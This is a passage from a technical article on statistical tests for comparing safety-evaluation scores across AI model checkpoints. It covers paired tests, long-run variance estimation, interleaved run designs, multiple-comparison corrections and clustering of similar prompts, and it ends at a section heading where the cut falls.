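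The long-run variance of the difference is then $\Omega_A+\Omega_B-2\,\Omega_{AB}$.

If scores on different items are uncorrelated, only the $n$ pairs of scores that share an item contribute to the covariance between the two mean scores. With a variance of $\sigma^2$ in both runs and a correlation of $c$ between the two scores of an item, the variance of the difference between the means is $2\sigma^2(1-c)/n$. The two-sample test uses $2\sigma^2/n$, which is too large whenever $c$ is positive. At $c=0.6$, the correct standard error is $\sqrt{0.4}\approx 63\%$ of the one the test uses. Two equally safe checkpoints would then give a significant result 0.2% of the time instead of 5%, and the test would miss many real changes.

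Suppose that checkpoints A and B, with 40 and 60 failures, had answered the same 400 items:

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 32 | 8 |
| A passes | 28 | 332 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.61. Pairing the scores by item reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.33 points to 1.48 and raises the t-statistic from 2.14 to 3.38. If these were the true rates, a paired test would detect the change 92% of the time, compared with 61% for the two-sample test on the same scores.

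Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the item-by-item difference is about the same as the variance of one model's scores. For two models with equal variances, this implies a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. The correlation is lower when a model's answers to the same question vary a lot, because the two models don't share that variation. Averaging several answers per item reduces the variation. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the difference between two models with about 50% accuracy must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test that also averages over answers. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the correlation between safety scores could be different.

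Scores from closely related models can be more strongly correlated. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models with compressed versions of themselves. In a typical case, accuracy is about 50% and 10% of the item scores flip, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. Ignoring the pairing then overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2. In one test, storing part of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory at lower precision reduced accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 items. The drop was clear with the paired standard error of 0.19 points, but it would not have been significant at the 5% level with an unpaired standard error of about 0.44 points.

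### The paired difference test

The remedy is to subtract the two scores of each item and test whether the average of the differences is zero:

$$d_t=y_{B,t}-y_{A,t},\qquad t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega_d/n}}$$

Here $\hat\Omega_d$ is a series estimate of the long-run variance of the differences, computed with $K$ waves, and the threshold comes from a t-distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. The analyst doesn't need to estimate $\Omega_{AB}$ separately, because the differences already account for it.

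Economists use the same test to compare forecasts. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, Diebold and Mariano (1995) computed a loss, such as the squared error, for each of two forecasts of the same quantity and tested whether the average difference in loss was zero. Their test allows forecast errors to be correlated over time and between the two forecasts. Hounyo and Kim describe it as a special case of two-sample inference for paired samples, and they recognise its advantage in that case.

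The original Diebold–Mariano test uses the normal threshold, which gives too many false alarms in short series. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, an R package for these tests, simulated 75 forecasts at a time. Forecasts that look further ahead have more strongly dependent errors. The false-alarm rates in one of their two designs were:

| Method | 1 step ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, normal threshold | 4.7% | 16.0% |
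| Newey–West, $S=1.3\,n^{1/2}$, normal threshold | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Newey–West, $S=1.3\,n^{1/2}$, fixed-bandwidth threshold | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Cosines, $K=0.4\,n^{2/3}$, t-threshold | 5.2% | 4.5% |

The second and third rows use the same statistic, so they differ only because of the threshold. The cosine test also had more power than the original test with 1,000 one-step-ahead forecasts and equalised false-alarm rates, detecting a real difference 81% of the time compared with 75%.

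If the differences between A and B had a design factor of 1.5, their standard error would be 1.81 points and the statistic would be 2.76. With 21 cosines, the p-value would be about 0.01.

Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom. Two runs with 12 waves each give the two-sample test up to 24 degrees of freedom, while a single series of 12 differences has 12. This raises the threshold from 2.06 to 2.18, which a correlation of about 0.1 is enough to offset. With five waves, the correlation needed is 0.25.

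The design factor of the differences can be very different from that of either run. Suppose that 60% of the variance in each run comes from the items and is common to both checkpoints. If this common part has a design factor of 3, because hard items come in clusters, and the rest is independent noise, each run has a design factor of $0.6\times3+0.4=2.2$. The differences have a design factor of 1, because the subtraction removes the clusters. If instead the items are unrelated and the remaining noise has a factor of 3, perhaps because a grader malfunctions for a while in each run separately, the runs have a factor of 1.8 and the differences have a factor of 3. Pairing still lowers the standard error by 18%, but an analyst who applied the single-run factor of 1.8 to the differences would get too many false alarms.

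Subtracting one checkpoint's scores from the other's can also remove trends. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, notes that two forecasters' errors may share a component with no stable average, which cancels in the difference. Similarly, if the hardest prompts come last, both checkpoints fail more often towards the end, but the difference between them may stay level. The test requires only that the difference series have a constant mean and variance and a stable pattern of autocorrelation. Diebold recommends checking this by plotting the series, examining its autocorrelations and testing for trends and breaks.

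When scores are 0 or 1 and the items are independent, a simpler choice is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947. It uses only the 36 items on which A and B disagree, because only those show a change. If the checkpoints are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 has a probability of 0.001. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version to look for losses of accuracy. McNemar's test ignores serial dependence, so bursts of disagreements would make its p-value too small.

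Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping items whose score is unlikely to flip. In a test with 12,032 questions, 5,604 never flipped in ten noisy runs of the original model, and the rest contained 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that lower-precision memory caused. Dropping items saves computing time but is risky in a safety evaluation, because a new checkpoint may answer a prompt that every earlier checkpoint refused.

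### When the two-sample test is still right

The Welch-type HAR test remains the right choice when the two runs are independent. They are independent if each checkpoint receives a fresh random sample of items. They are also independent if the checkpoints serve separate streams of traffic from different users, provided the streams share no disturbances, such as a news event that changes what everyone asks about.

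Some evaluations replace part of their items between checkpoints. If $m$ of the $n$ items are common to both runs and the items are otherwise unrelated, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-c\,\frac mn\right)$$

With half of the items in common and $c=0.6$, the correct standard error is 84% of the two-sample one.

### Pairing by item and pairing by time

Two runs on the same items often differ in item order and date. Suppose checkpoint A ran on Monday in one random order and checkpoint B ran on Tuesday in another. Subtracting the scores item by item removes the effect of item difficulty but leaves any disturbances from each day, such as a grader fault or a time-of-day effect.

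No ordering of the differences captures both days' disturbances. In Monday's order, Monday's disturbances still affect neighbouring differences, so the long-run variance includes them, but Tuesday's are scattered across the series and look like independent noise. If these disturbances account for all the variance left after the subtraction, and have a design factor of 3 on both days, the estimate is two-thirds of the true value and the false-alarm rate is about 11%. To correct this, the analyst can compute the long-run variance in each order, add the two estimates, and subtract the ordinary variance of the differences. However, the result may be negative, and no simple t-threshold applies to it.

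Pairing scores by time instead of by item matches the first item scored in one run to the first item scored in the other, and so on. This does not use the correlation between scores on the same item, and it removes a disturbance only if the disturbance occurred at the same point in both runs.

A disturbance that lasts for a whole run is worse because, like a judge's constant bias, it does not show up in the long-run variance. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) paired its comparisons of AI agents by task, simulated user, language and repetition, but notes that pairing cannot remove drift common to a period. Repeating the experiment with the conditions in reverse order would have reduced the problem, but the study did not do this. These errors can be large. In *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, Abedi and Brecht applied common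 methods of scheduling trials to measurements from Amazon's cloud. Some of these methods showed a 38% difference between two identical systems, at a confidence level of 95%.

The solution is to run both checkpoints on each item at nearly the same time:

1. Put the items in random order.
2. For each item, choose at random which checkpoint answers first, then send the item to both in immediate succession.
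3. Grade the two answers together, with the same grader.
4. List the differences in the order of execution and apply the paired test.

Each difference now compares scores on the same item under almost the same conditions, so pairing by item also pairs by time. Step 2 randomizes which checkpoint goes first because going second might change the score. If A always went first, any such effect would bias the comparison, but a random order averages it out.

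*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this design for engineering experiments in general. Software engineers call it randomized multiple interleaved trials. *Increasing Efficiency and Result Reliability of Continuous Benchmarking for FaaS Applications* (2024) describes a form in which both versions of a program run on the same machine, in a new random order for each repetition.

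In *Duet Benchmarking*, Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020) ran the two programs they were comparing at the same time. Compared with random interleaving, this made confidence intervals for relative speed about 5 times narrower on one set of benchmarks and 37 times narrower on another. The gain almost disappeared when they shuffled the measurements so that each pair came from different moments, which shows that the gain came from the shared timing. The gain for safety scores is probably much smaller, because a busy server always slows a program down but doesn't necessarily change a model's answers.

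Some language-model experiments already control for timing. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) balanced the positions of its experimental conditions in the schedule, which kept changes over time from favouring one condition. All 320 requests were sent within about eight minutes, but the average time to generate an answer still fell from 13.0 seconds in the first half to 11.7 in the second.

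Interleaving requires the developer to run the old checkpoint again instead of reusing its stored scores, which roughly doubles the computation for each comparison. It also requires both checkpoints to be available at once. If only one fits on the hardware, the developer can split the work into blocks and run them in the order A, B, B, A. A steady drift then cancels, because the blocks of both checkpoints have the same average position.

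### A sequence of checkpoints

Training produces a long series of checkpoints, and the obvious procedure is to compare each with the one before. These comparisons are not independent of each other. Write the average score of checkpoint $j$ as

$$\bar y_j=\mu_j+s+e_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is its true failure rate, $s$ is the effect of the particular items, and $e_j$ is noise with variance $v$ that is independent between checkpoints. The item effect cancels in every difference. Two adjacent differences, $\bar y_1-\bar y_0$ and $\bar y_2-\bar y_1$, each have a noise variance of $2v$. They share $e_1$ with opposite signs, so their covariance is $-v$ and their correlation is $-1/2$. If bad luck makes one checkpoint look two standard errors worse than the last, the next checkpoint will on average look one standard error better. A developer could easily mistake this for a problem that appeared and was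 then partly fixed.

Adjacent tests are also bad at finding slow drift. Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.5 percentage points per checkpoint and each difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. An adjacent test at the 5% level detects the rise only 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. After ten steps, the failure rate is 5 points higher than at the start. A comparison with a fixed baseline has the same standard error, because the noise of the checkpoints in between cancels, so the expected statistic is 3.3 and the power is 92%.

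The standard error may grow as checkpoints get further apart, because their scores on individual items become less correlated. If the correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the standard error would rise to 1.84 points and the power would be 78%. Comparisons with a fixed baseline also share the baseline's noise, so an unusually high baseline score makes every later checkpoint look worse. Scoring the baseline several times reduces this risk.

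A steady drift is even easier to detect with all the checkpoints. For checkpoints 0 to 10, the developer can fit a straight line to the eleven scores of each item:

$$b_t=\frac{1}{110}\sum_{j=0}^{10}(j-5)\,y_{j,t}$$

and then test the average slope exactly like the average difference, with a long-run variance computed from the series $b_t$. In the example, the average slope has a standard error of 0.10 points per checkpoint, so the expected statistic is 4.9 instead of 3.3. A sudden change at the last checkpoint would hardly affect the slope, however, so the trend test should supplement the other comparisons.

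Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can also help detect a difference between runs. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. The paired statistic was 1.7 with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints.

### Correcting for many tests

Ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The correlation between adjacent differences lowers this rate only slightly. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of ten tests needs a p-value of at most 0.5%. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next smallest with 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods work whatever the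 correlation between the tests.

The correction greatly reduces power when there are few waves. For ten tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 2.81 under the normal distribution, 3.14 with 21 degrees of freedom and 4.77 with five. Under the normal distribution, the correction lowers the power to detect the five-point drift from 92% to 70%. A developer should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance, such as each release candidate against the last released model.

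Developers often don't know in advance how many checkpoints there will be. They can then test the $j$th checkpoint at a level of $0.05/[j(j+1)]$. These levels never add up to more than 5%, however long training continues, but the level for the tenth test is only 0.045%. Newer methods also control the overall error without fixing the number of tests in advance. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) proves that, after any number of evaluation runs, the chance that any of them has led to a false claim of superiority stays below the chosen level. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) pursues the same aim for rankings and uses item scores from 395 models.

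*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes a single test of whether any models in a fixed set differ, followed by tests of each pair, corrected for multiple comparisons. The single test is an analysis of variance that separates the effect of the model from the effect of the question. With two models, it is equivalent to the ordinary paired t-test. In simulations of four equally good models, uncorrected tests of the six pairs gave at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 4% after a Bonferroni correction and 5% for the single test.

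Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. The single test gave a p-value of 0.0005 when it accounted for the questions and 0.013 when it ignored them.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, use corrected paired tests to give each model a range of plausible ranks. They studied 15 models on 57 subjects with 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate unit, each model received a single rank. When they treated subjects as the units, several ranges overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The average differences were the same in both analyses, but the second accounts for chance in which subjects the benchmark includes. A developer who wants to claim that a checkpoint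 is safer in general, and not only on the harm categories tested, should likewise treat the category as the unit.

A test with an indifference margin gives a positive result only if the difference is significantly larger than a stated amount, such as two percentage points. Such tests are useful for long evaluations of many checkpoints, where even trivial changes can become significant.

Neither of these methods uses the order in which the items ran. A developer can combine them with the paired HAR test by computing each pair's p-value from a long-run variance and then applying Holm's correction, which needs only the p-values.

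## What the test assumes about dependence

The two-sample and paired tests both use the slow fluctuations within a run to estimate how much the run's average would vary over repeated runs. This requires that the true failure rate stay the same throughout the run, that results far apart be nearly unrelated, that the long-run variance be positive and finite, and that extreme results not dominate the variance estimate. For the paired test, these conditions apply to the item-by-item differences.

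### The formal conditions

Write each result as $y_t=\mu+u_t$, where $\mu$ is the same for every item and the deviations $u_t$ have mean zero. Hounyo and Kim assume a functional central limit theorem:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{\lfloor xn\rfloor}u_t\;\Rightarrow\;\sqrt{\Omega}\,W(x),\qquad 0\le x\le 1,\quad 0<\Omega<\infty$$

Here $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normal, with variance equal to the interval's length. An ordinary central limit theorem covers only the total at $x=1$, while the functional version covers the whole path, so the sums of any ten separate blocks of a long run are nearly independent and normal. The test requires this because each wave weights the parts of the run differently.

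This condition is enough for the t-distribution with a fixed number of waves and equal long-run variances. For the normal threshold and the bootstrap, Hounyo and Kim also need the estimated long-run variance to converge to the true one. They therefore assume that the joint moments of up to four results depend only on the gaps between them, and that

$$\sum_{h}|h|^3\,|\gamma_h|<\infty,\qquad \sum_{h_1,h_2,h_3}|\kappa(h_1,h_2,h_3)|<\infty$$

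The fourth cumulant $\kappa$ is the average product of four deviations minus the value that average would have in a normal series with the same autocovariances. It affects the precision of a variance estimate because the estimate is built from products of two deviations, so its own variance involves products of four. The first condition holds if the autocovariances decline geometrically, as in an autoregression, but if they decline like $h^{-a}$, it holds only when $a$ is greater than 4.

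Statisticians often derive these conditions from mixing, which means that the distant past says almost nothing about the future. The mixing coefficient $\alpha(m)$ is the largest possible value of

$$|P(E\cap F)-P(E)P(F)|$$

where event $E$ depends only on results up to some item and event $F$ only on results at least $m$ items later. A series is mixing if $\alpha(m)$ goes to zero. For pass-or-fail scores, the autocovariance at lag $h$ is itself a difference of this kind, with "fails now" and "fails $h$ items later" as the events, so it can never exceed $\alpha(h)$.

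Series with heavier tails need faster mixing. According to *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (Casini, Deng and Perron, 2021), a series with $4\nu$ finite moments meets the cumulant condition if $\alpha(m)$ falls faster than $m^{-3\nu/(\nu-1)}$. Scores between 0 and 1 have finite moments of every order, so any rate faster than $m^{-3}$ is enough for them. A rate faster than $m^{-4}$ also meets the condition on the autocovariances.

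Because the scores are bounded, they satisfy the moment conditions, but the dependence between them need not fade as items get further apart. Suppose a single fair coin toss decides whether all the items in a run pass or all fail. Each score is 0 or 1 with a mean of one half, yet the average over the run is always 0 or 1, however long the run is.

### A shift shared by the whole run

A milder version of the coin toss is a random shift $a$ that affects every item in a run equally, such as a slightly stricter grader:

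$$y_t=\mu+a+u_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\tau^2+\frac{\Omega}{n}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the shift from run to run. The deviations from the run's average are

$$y_t-\bar y=(\mu+a+u_t)-(\mu+a+\bar u)=u_t-\bar u$$

The shift has cancelled, so kernels, waves, blocks and the bootstrap all miss it.

When two checkpoints are equally safe, the variance of the difference is $1+n\tau^2/\Omega$ times the test's estimate. For a failure rate of 10%, a design factor of 3 and shifts with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 2 percentage points, this factor is 1.6 with 400 items per run. The false-alarm rate is then 12%, even if the long-run variance $\Omega$ is known exactly. With 4,000 items per run it rises to 46%, because adding items reduces $\Omega/n$ but not $\tau^2$.

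The developer can detect the shift only by repeating the evaluation, and only if the shift varies independently from run to run. The developer can then treat each run's average as one observation and apply Welch's ordinary test. In the example, five runs of 400 items per checkpoint give a standard error of 2.1 points for the difference. With one run of 2,000 items per checkpoint, the true standard error is 3.3 points, but the long-run variance test would estimate it at only 1.6.

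### Trends and jumps

A change in the mean during a run has the opposite effect, because the estimator mistakes it for persistence. Casini and colleagues consider a series whose mean is $\mu_1$ for a share $f$ of its length and $\mu_2$ for the rest. In a long series, the jump raises the sample autocovariance at every fixed lag by the same amount:

$$d=f(1-f)(\mu_2-\mu_1)^2$$

Suppose that the items are independent, but the failure rate is 10% in the first half of a 400-item run and 20% in the second, because the harder prompts come last. Then $d$ is 0.0025, which adds only about 0.02 to each autocorrelation, but the long-run variance sums over many lags. With $K$ cosines, the estimate rises by roughly $nd/K$, so five cosines give about 2.5 times the correct value. If two checkpoints both show this pattern on separate samples of items, the gap between them must reach about 8.8 points to be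 significant, instead of 5.6.

A jump in the paired differences can make the test miss a large change. Suppose that checkpoints A and B get the same score on each of the first 360 items, but B fails all of the last 40 and A passes them, so the failure rate rises by 10 percentage points. With five cosines the paired statistic is 0.84, below the threshold of 2.57, and with 21 cosines it is 1.57, below the threshold of 2.08. A bigger jump would not change the statistic, because the jump's size multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. If the same 40 disagreements were scattered at random through the run, the statistic would be about 6.7.

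Whether the test's caution is right depends on what caused the disagreements. If the grader broke down for the last 40 items, the disagreements come from a single fault and are little evidence about safety. If those 40 items are the only ones about biological weapons, the test has missed a serious regression. Putting the items in random order separates the two cases, because a grader fault would still produce a burst of disagreements, while those caused by a weakness on one topic would be scattered.

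Economists have found the same problem in forecast comparisons. Casini and Perron (2021), in *Prewhitened Long-Run Variance Estimation Robust to Nonstationarity*, study the Diebold–Mariano test when one forecaster's errors grow for part of the period. They prove that if that part becomes a shrinking share of a growing sample, the test's power can fall to zero with both Newey–West and cosine estimators. In simulations by Casini and colleagues, power also fell towards zero as the increase in errors became larger.

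Casini and Perron estimate the autocovariances separately in short windows and then average over the windows, which avoids mixing stretches with different means. Tests that use this estimator alone can give too many false alarms when dependence is strong, so they first fit an autoregression within each block of the series to remove most of the dependence. Their simulations cover regressions and forecast comparisons, but not the Welch-type test.

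### Cycles

A regular cycle, such as a daily one in the load on a server, averages out over many periods but not over part of one. If the failure rate swings by $A$ either side of its mean and the run covers $L$ periods, the bias of the average is at most

$$A\,\frac{|\sin(\pi L)|}{\pi L}$$

If the failure rate swings 3 points above and below its average each day, a six-hour run can miss that average by 2.7 points, while a 54-hour run can miss it by at most 0.3. Two six-hour runs, one centered on the daily peak and the other on the low point, would differ by 5.4 points on average even if the model had not changed. With 400 independent items in each run and an average failure rate near 10%, the difference would be significant 72% of the time.

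A cycle that completes many periods is also mostly harmless to the variance estimate. A cycle with 20 periods in the run corresponds to the fortieth cosine, so an estimate from the first 21 cosines excludes it. A cycle with only one or two periods inflates the slowest coefficients, as a trend does, and somewhat reduces the test's power.

### Near-permanent persistence

The functional central limit theorem holds for any autoregression with a lag-1 correlation below 1, but a run may be too short for it to be a good approximation. Sun (2014), in *Fixed-smoothing Asymptotics and Asymptotic F and t Tests*, studies this problem by letting the correlation approach 1 as the run grows:

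$$r=1-\frac cn$$

With $c$ fixed, the dependence always extends over the same share of the run, so a longer run doesn't improve the approximation. The wave coefficients are then correlated with the average and with each other, and the t-distribution no longer applies. Sun derives larger thresholds that depend on $c$.

The table shows false-alarm rates at the 5% level from Sun's simulations of a single average. The first three columns of results use the ordinary t-threshold.

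| Waves | 200 results, $r=0.9$ | 400 results, $r=0.95$ | 200 results, $r=0.95$ | 200 results, $r=0.95$, Sun's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 12 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 26.4% | 10.3% |
| 24 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 41.5% | 11.1% |

The first two columns are almost identical because $c$ is 20 in both, although one series is twice as long. Sun's threshold removes most of the excess at $c=10$ and has little downside when dependence is weak. It cannot remove all the excess because Sun estimates $c$ as $n(1-\hat r)$, and no method can estimate $c$ consistently from one series.

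These simulations use normal noise, and pass-or-fail scores are harder to compare. With a failure rate of 10% and $r=0.95$, failures come in bursts of about 22 items, so a run of 400 items contains fewer than two bursts on average. Changing the test's threshold can't make up for so little information, so the developer needs longer or additional runs.

### Long memory

In a series with long memory, the autocovariances fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. McElroy and Politis (2011), in *Fixed-b Asymptotics for the Studentized Mean from Time Series*, measure its strength by the rate at which the sum grows:

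$$\sum_{|h|<n}\gamma_h\approx C\,n^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Under long memory, the variance of the average is proportional to $n^{\beta-1}$ instead of $1/n$. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items under short memory, about ten times as many at $\beta=0.4$, and about a thousand times as many at $\beta=0.8$.

McElroy and Politis simulated series of 1,000 results and checked how often a 95% interval missed the true mean. With the Newey–West weights, a bandwidth of 200 and the usual fixed-bandwidth thresholds, the interval missed 5.1% of the time under short memory, 24.5% at $\beta=0.4$ and 52.9% at $\beta=0.8$. When they used every lag, the miss rates at those two values of $\beta$ were still 18.4% and 43.8%.

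They also estimated $\beta$ from each series and used the estimate to choose the threshold. At the bandwidth of 200, this lowered the two error rates to 10.5% and 29.4%, but raised the rate under short memory to 7.5%. Estimates of $\beta$ are noisy, so the thresholds chosen from them are noisy too.

Long memory is also hard to tell apart from a jump in the mean, because jumps produce sample autocovariances that fade just as slowly, as Casini and colleagues show. The two call for opposite corrections, since a jump makes the test too cautious and long memory makes it raise too many false alarms.

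### Dependence that changes during a run

The mean can stay constant while the strength of the dependence changes, for example if a grader becomes overloaded halfway through. Write $\Omega(x)$ for the long-run variance at position $x$ in the run, with $x$ going from 0 to 1. The covariance between a wave coefficient and the scaled average $\sqrt n\,\bar y$ is then

$$\int_0^1\phi_k(x)\,\Omega(x)\,dx$$

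When $\Omega(x)$ is constant, the correlation between the average and the first cosine coefficient is zero, because the cosine wave averages zero. If $\Omega(x)$ is three times as large in the second half of the run as in the first, the correlation is −0.45. A longer run does not reduce it, so the statistic does not have a t-distribution even in the limit.

Casini (2021), in *The Fixed-b Limiting Distribution and the ERP of HAR Tests Under Nonstationarity*, proves the general result that the correct thresholds for fixed-bandwidth tests depend on how the variance and the dependence change over time. Thresholds that assume both are constant therefore remain wrong however long the series is. Tests using estimators that converge to the average long-run variance are still valid with the normal threshold, although that threshold has other problems in short runs.

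The error often makes the test too cautious. Casini and colleagues simulated series of 200 results in which the first 20 had a lag-1 correlation of 0.9 and the rest about 0.2. Tests that estimated the long-run variance using cosines or all lags gave far fewer false alarms than intended and lost power. For the paired test, the t-test on block averages is safer because it tolerates unequal variances between blocks.

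### What diagnostics can show

A developer should first plot the scores in run order, smoothed over perhaps 20 items, to look for trends, jumps and bursts. The usual next step is an autocorrelation plot, which shows $\hat\rho_h$ at each lag $h$ with a band of $\pm1.96/\sqrt n$. If the items are independent, about 95% of the values fall inside the band.

For 400 items, the band is ±0.098. In the earlier example of clusters of 20 items with a correlation of 0.1, the largest true autocorrelation is 0.095, which falls inside the band. A typical plot would show nothing unusual, even though Welch's test gives a false alarm 25% of the time.

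The Ljung–Box test combines the first $m$ lags into one statistic:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{h=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_h^2}{n-h}$$

If the items are independent, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. Combining lags helps to detect weak correlations that persist, but finding no autocorrelation does not establish independence. If the correlation within clusters were 0.05, a Ljung–Box test on 20 lags would usually miss it in a run of 400 items, yet Welch's test would have a false-alarm rate of 16%. A developer should therefore not use the Ljung–Box test to decide whether the ordinary Welch test is safe.

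A clear autocorrelation is also ambiguous, because a change in the failure rate can produce one even when the items are independent. If the rate jumps from 5% to 45% halfway through a run of independent items, the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.21. Casini and colleagues simulated a series whose dependence changed after 20 results, and the autocorrelation plot for the whole series showed more persistence than the plot for either part. Separate plots for different parts of a run can reveal such changes.

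Another check is to estimate the long-run variance with several values of $K$. For 400 items, the table gives the approximate average estimate divided by the ordinary variance within each part of the run. The last column gives the value the test needs.

| Situation | $K=5$ | $K=10$ | $K=21$ | $K=50$ | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Autoregression, $r=0.8$ | 8.9 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
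| Clusters of 20, correlation 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Failure rate jumps from 10% to 20% halfway | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent items, run-wide shift of 2 points | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

An estimate that falls as $K$ grows suggests slow fluctuations. If these come from real persistence, smaller values of $K$ give more accurate estimates, but if they come from a jump in the mean, larger values do. The estimates alone cannot show which case applies. They also cannot distinguish a shift that affects the whole run from independence.

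A single run also gives only rough estimates of these numbers, especially at small $K$. Averaging the estimates over several earlier runs makes the pattern clearer and lets the developer fix $K$ before seeing the new scores.

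## Evaluation items ordered by run time

Results from neighbouring evaluation items can be correlated because the items are similar, as paraphrases of one harmful request are, or because conditions such as server load change during the run. Reordering the items can separate similar ones, but it does not affect when conditions change. A long-run variance depends on the order of the results, so it can capture the correlation between similar items only if they run close together.

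### Groups of similar items

Suppose that an evaluation has 1,000 items in 100 groups of 10, and that any two results in the same group have a correlation of 0.3. For groups of $m$ items with a within-group correlation of $\rho$, the design factor is

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho=1+9\times0.3=3.7$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published this formula in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers that label several texts by the same person. It defines $\rho$ as the share of the variance between groups. Here the 1,000 items carry as much information as 270 independent ones.

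If each group runs as a block, the long-run variance picks this up. At lag $h$, a fraction $1-h/10$ of the pairs fall in the same group, so the average autocorrelation is $0.3(1-h/10)$ and

$$\frac{\Omega}{\gamma_0}=1+2\sum_{h=1}^{9}0.3\left(1-\frac{h}{10}\right)=3.7$$

With 40 cosines, the number that the Lazarus rule gives for 1,000 items, the estimate averages about 3.6.

Now shuffle the items. Any two places in the order hold items from the same group with probability 9/999, so the correlation between any two results is $c=0.3\times9/999\approx0.003$, whatever the lag. No autocorrelation plot would show this, since the band for 1,000 items is ±0.062. But each item still has 999 partners, and the variance of the average counts them all:

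$$1+999\,c=3.7$$

The uncertainty is the same as before. The wave coefficients, however, no longer reflect it. Each wave sums to zero over the run, so a correlation that is equal for all pairs cancels, just as a run-wide shift does, and

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z_k)}{\gamma_0}=1-c=0.997$$

The estimated design factor is now 1.0 instead of 3.6. If two equally safe checkpoints each received their own sample of groups, the test would report a difference 31% of the time.

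The clustered standard error that Miller uses avoids this because it relies on group labels and ignores the order:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\Big[\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\bar y)\Big]^2$$

With groups of equal size, the analyst can get nearly the same result by averaging each group and applying the ordinary Welch test to the 100 averages per checkpoint. For failure rates of 10% and 14% on separate samples, treating the items as independent gives a t-statistic of 2.76 and a p-value of 0.006. With the design factor of 3.7, the t-statistic is 1.43 and the p-value is 0.15.

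Cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups and gives a false-alarm rate of 8 to 12% for a 5% test with 11 to 20 groups. Welch's test on group averages works better with few groups of equal size because its t-threshold adjusts for the small number of averages.

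### Which population the items stand for

The factor of 3.7 assumes that the 100 groups are a sample from a much larger set of groups. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that such an assumption has to be based on knowledge of how the data were collected, because it cannot be tested from the data alone. When researchers only observe a sample, clustering the standard errors is right if the population contains groups that are missing from the sample.

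The paper's main example is a simulated experiment on a population of ten million units in 100 groups. The treatment raises the outcome in half of the groups and lowers it in the other half. Each sample takes about 1% of the units at random, so every group is represented. Clustering made the standard error much larger, but across 10,000 samples the ordinary confidence intervals were accurate and the clustered ones were much too wide. A developer therefore cannot decide whether to cluster by computing both standard errors and keeping the larger.

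The right design factor for the 1,000 items depends on what the developer wants to know. The standard errors below assume a failure rate of 10%, and the last row assumes that a quarter of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers.

| Target | Sources of chance | Design factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in general | Groups, items and answers | 3.7 | 1.8 points |
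| All wordings of these 100 requests | Items within groups, and answers | 0.7 | 0.8 points |
| These 1,000 items exactly | Answers only | 0.25 | 0.5 points |

In the second row, the target includes every group, so the 30% of the variance that lies between groups no longer adds error. The long-run variance of the shuffled run gives a factor of 1.0, which is wrong for all three targets.

A developer needs the first row to claim that a checkpoint has become less safe for users. The last row suits a narrower question, such as whether a change in training altered behaviour on a fixed regression suite. Estimating that last factor requires more than one answer per item.

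### How similar real prompts are

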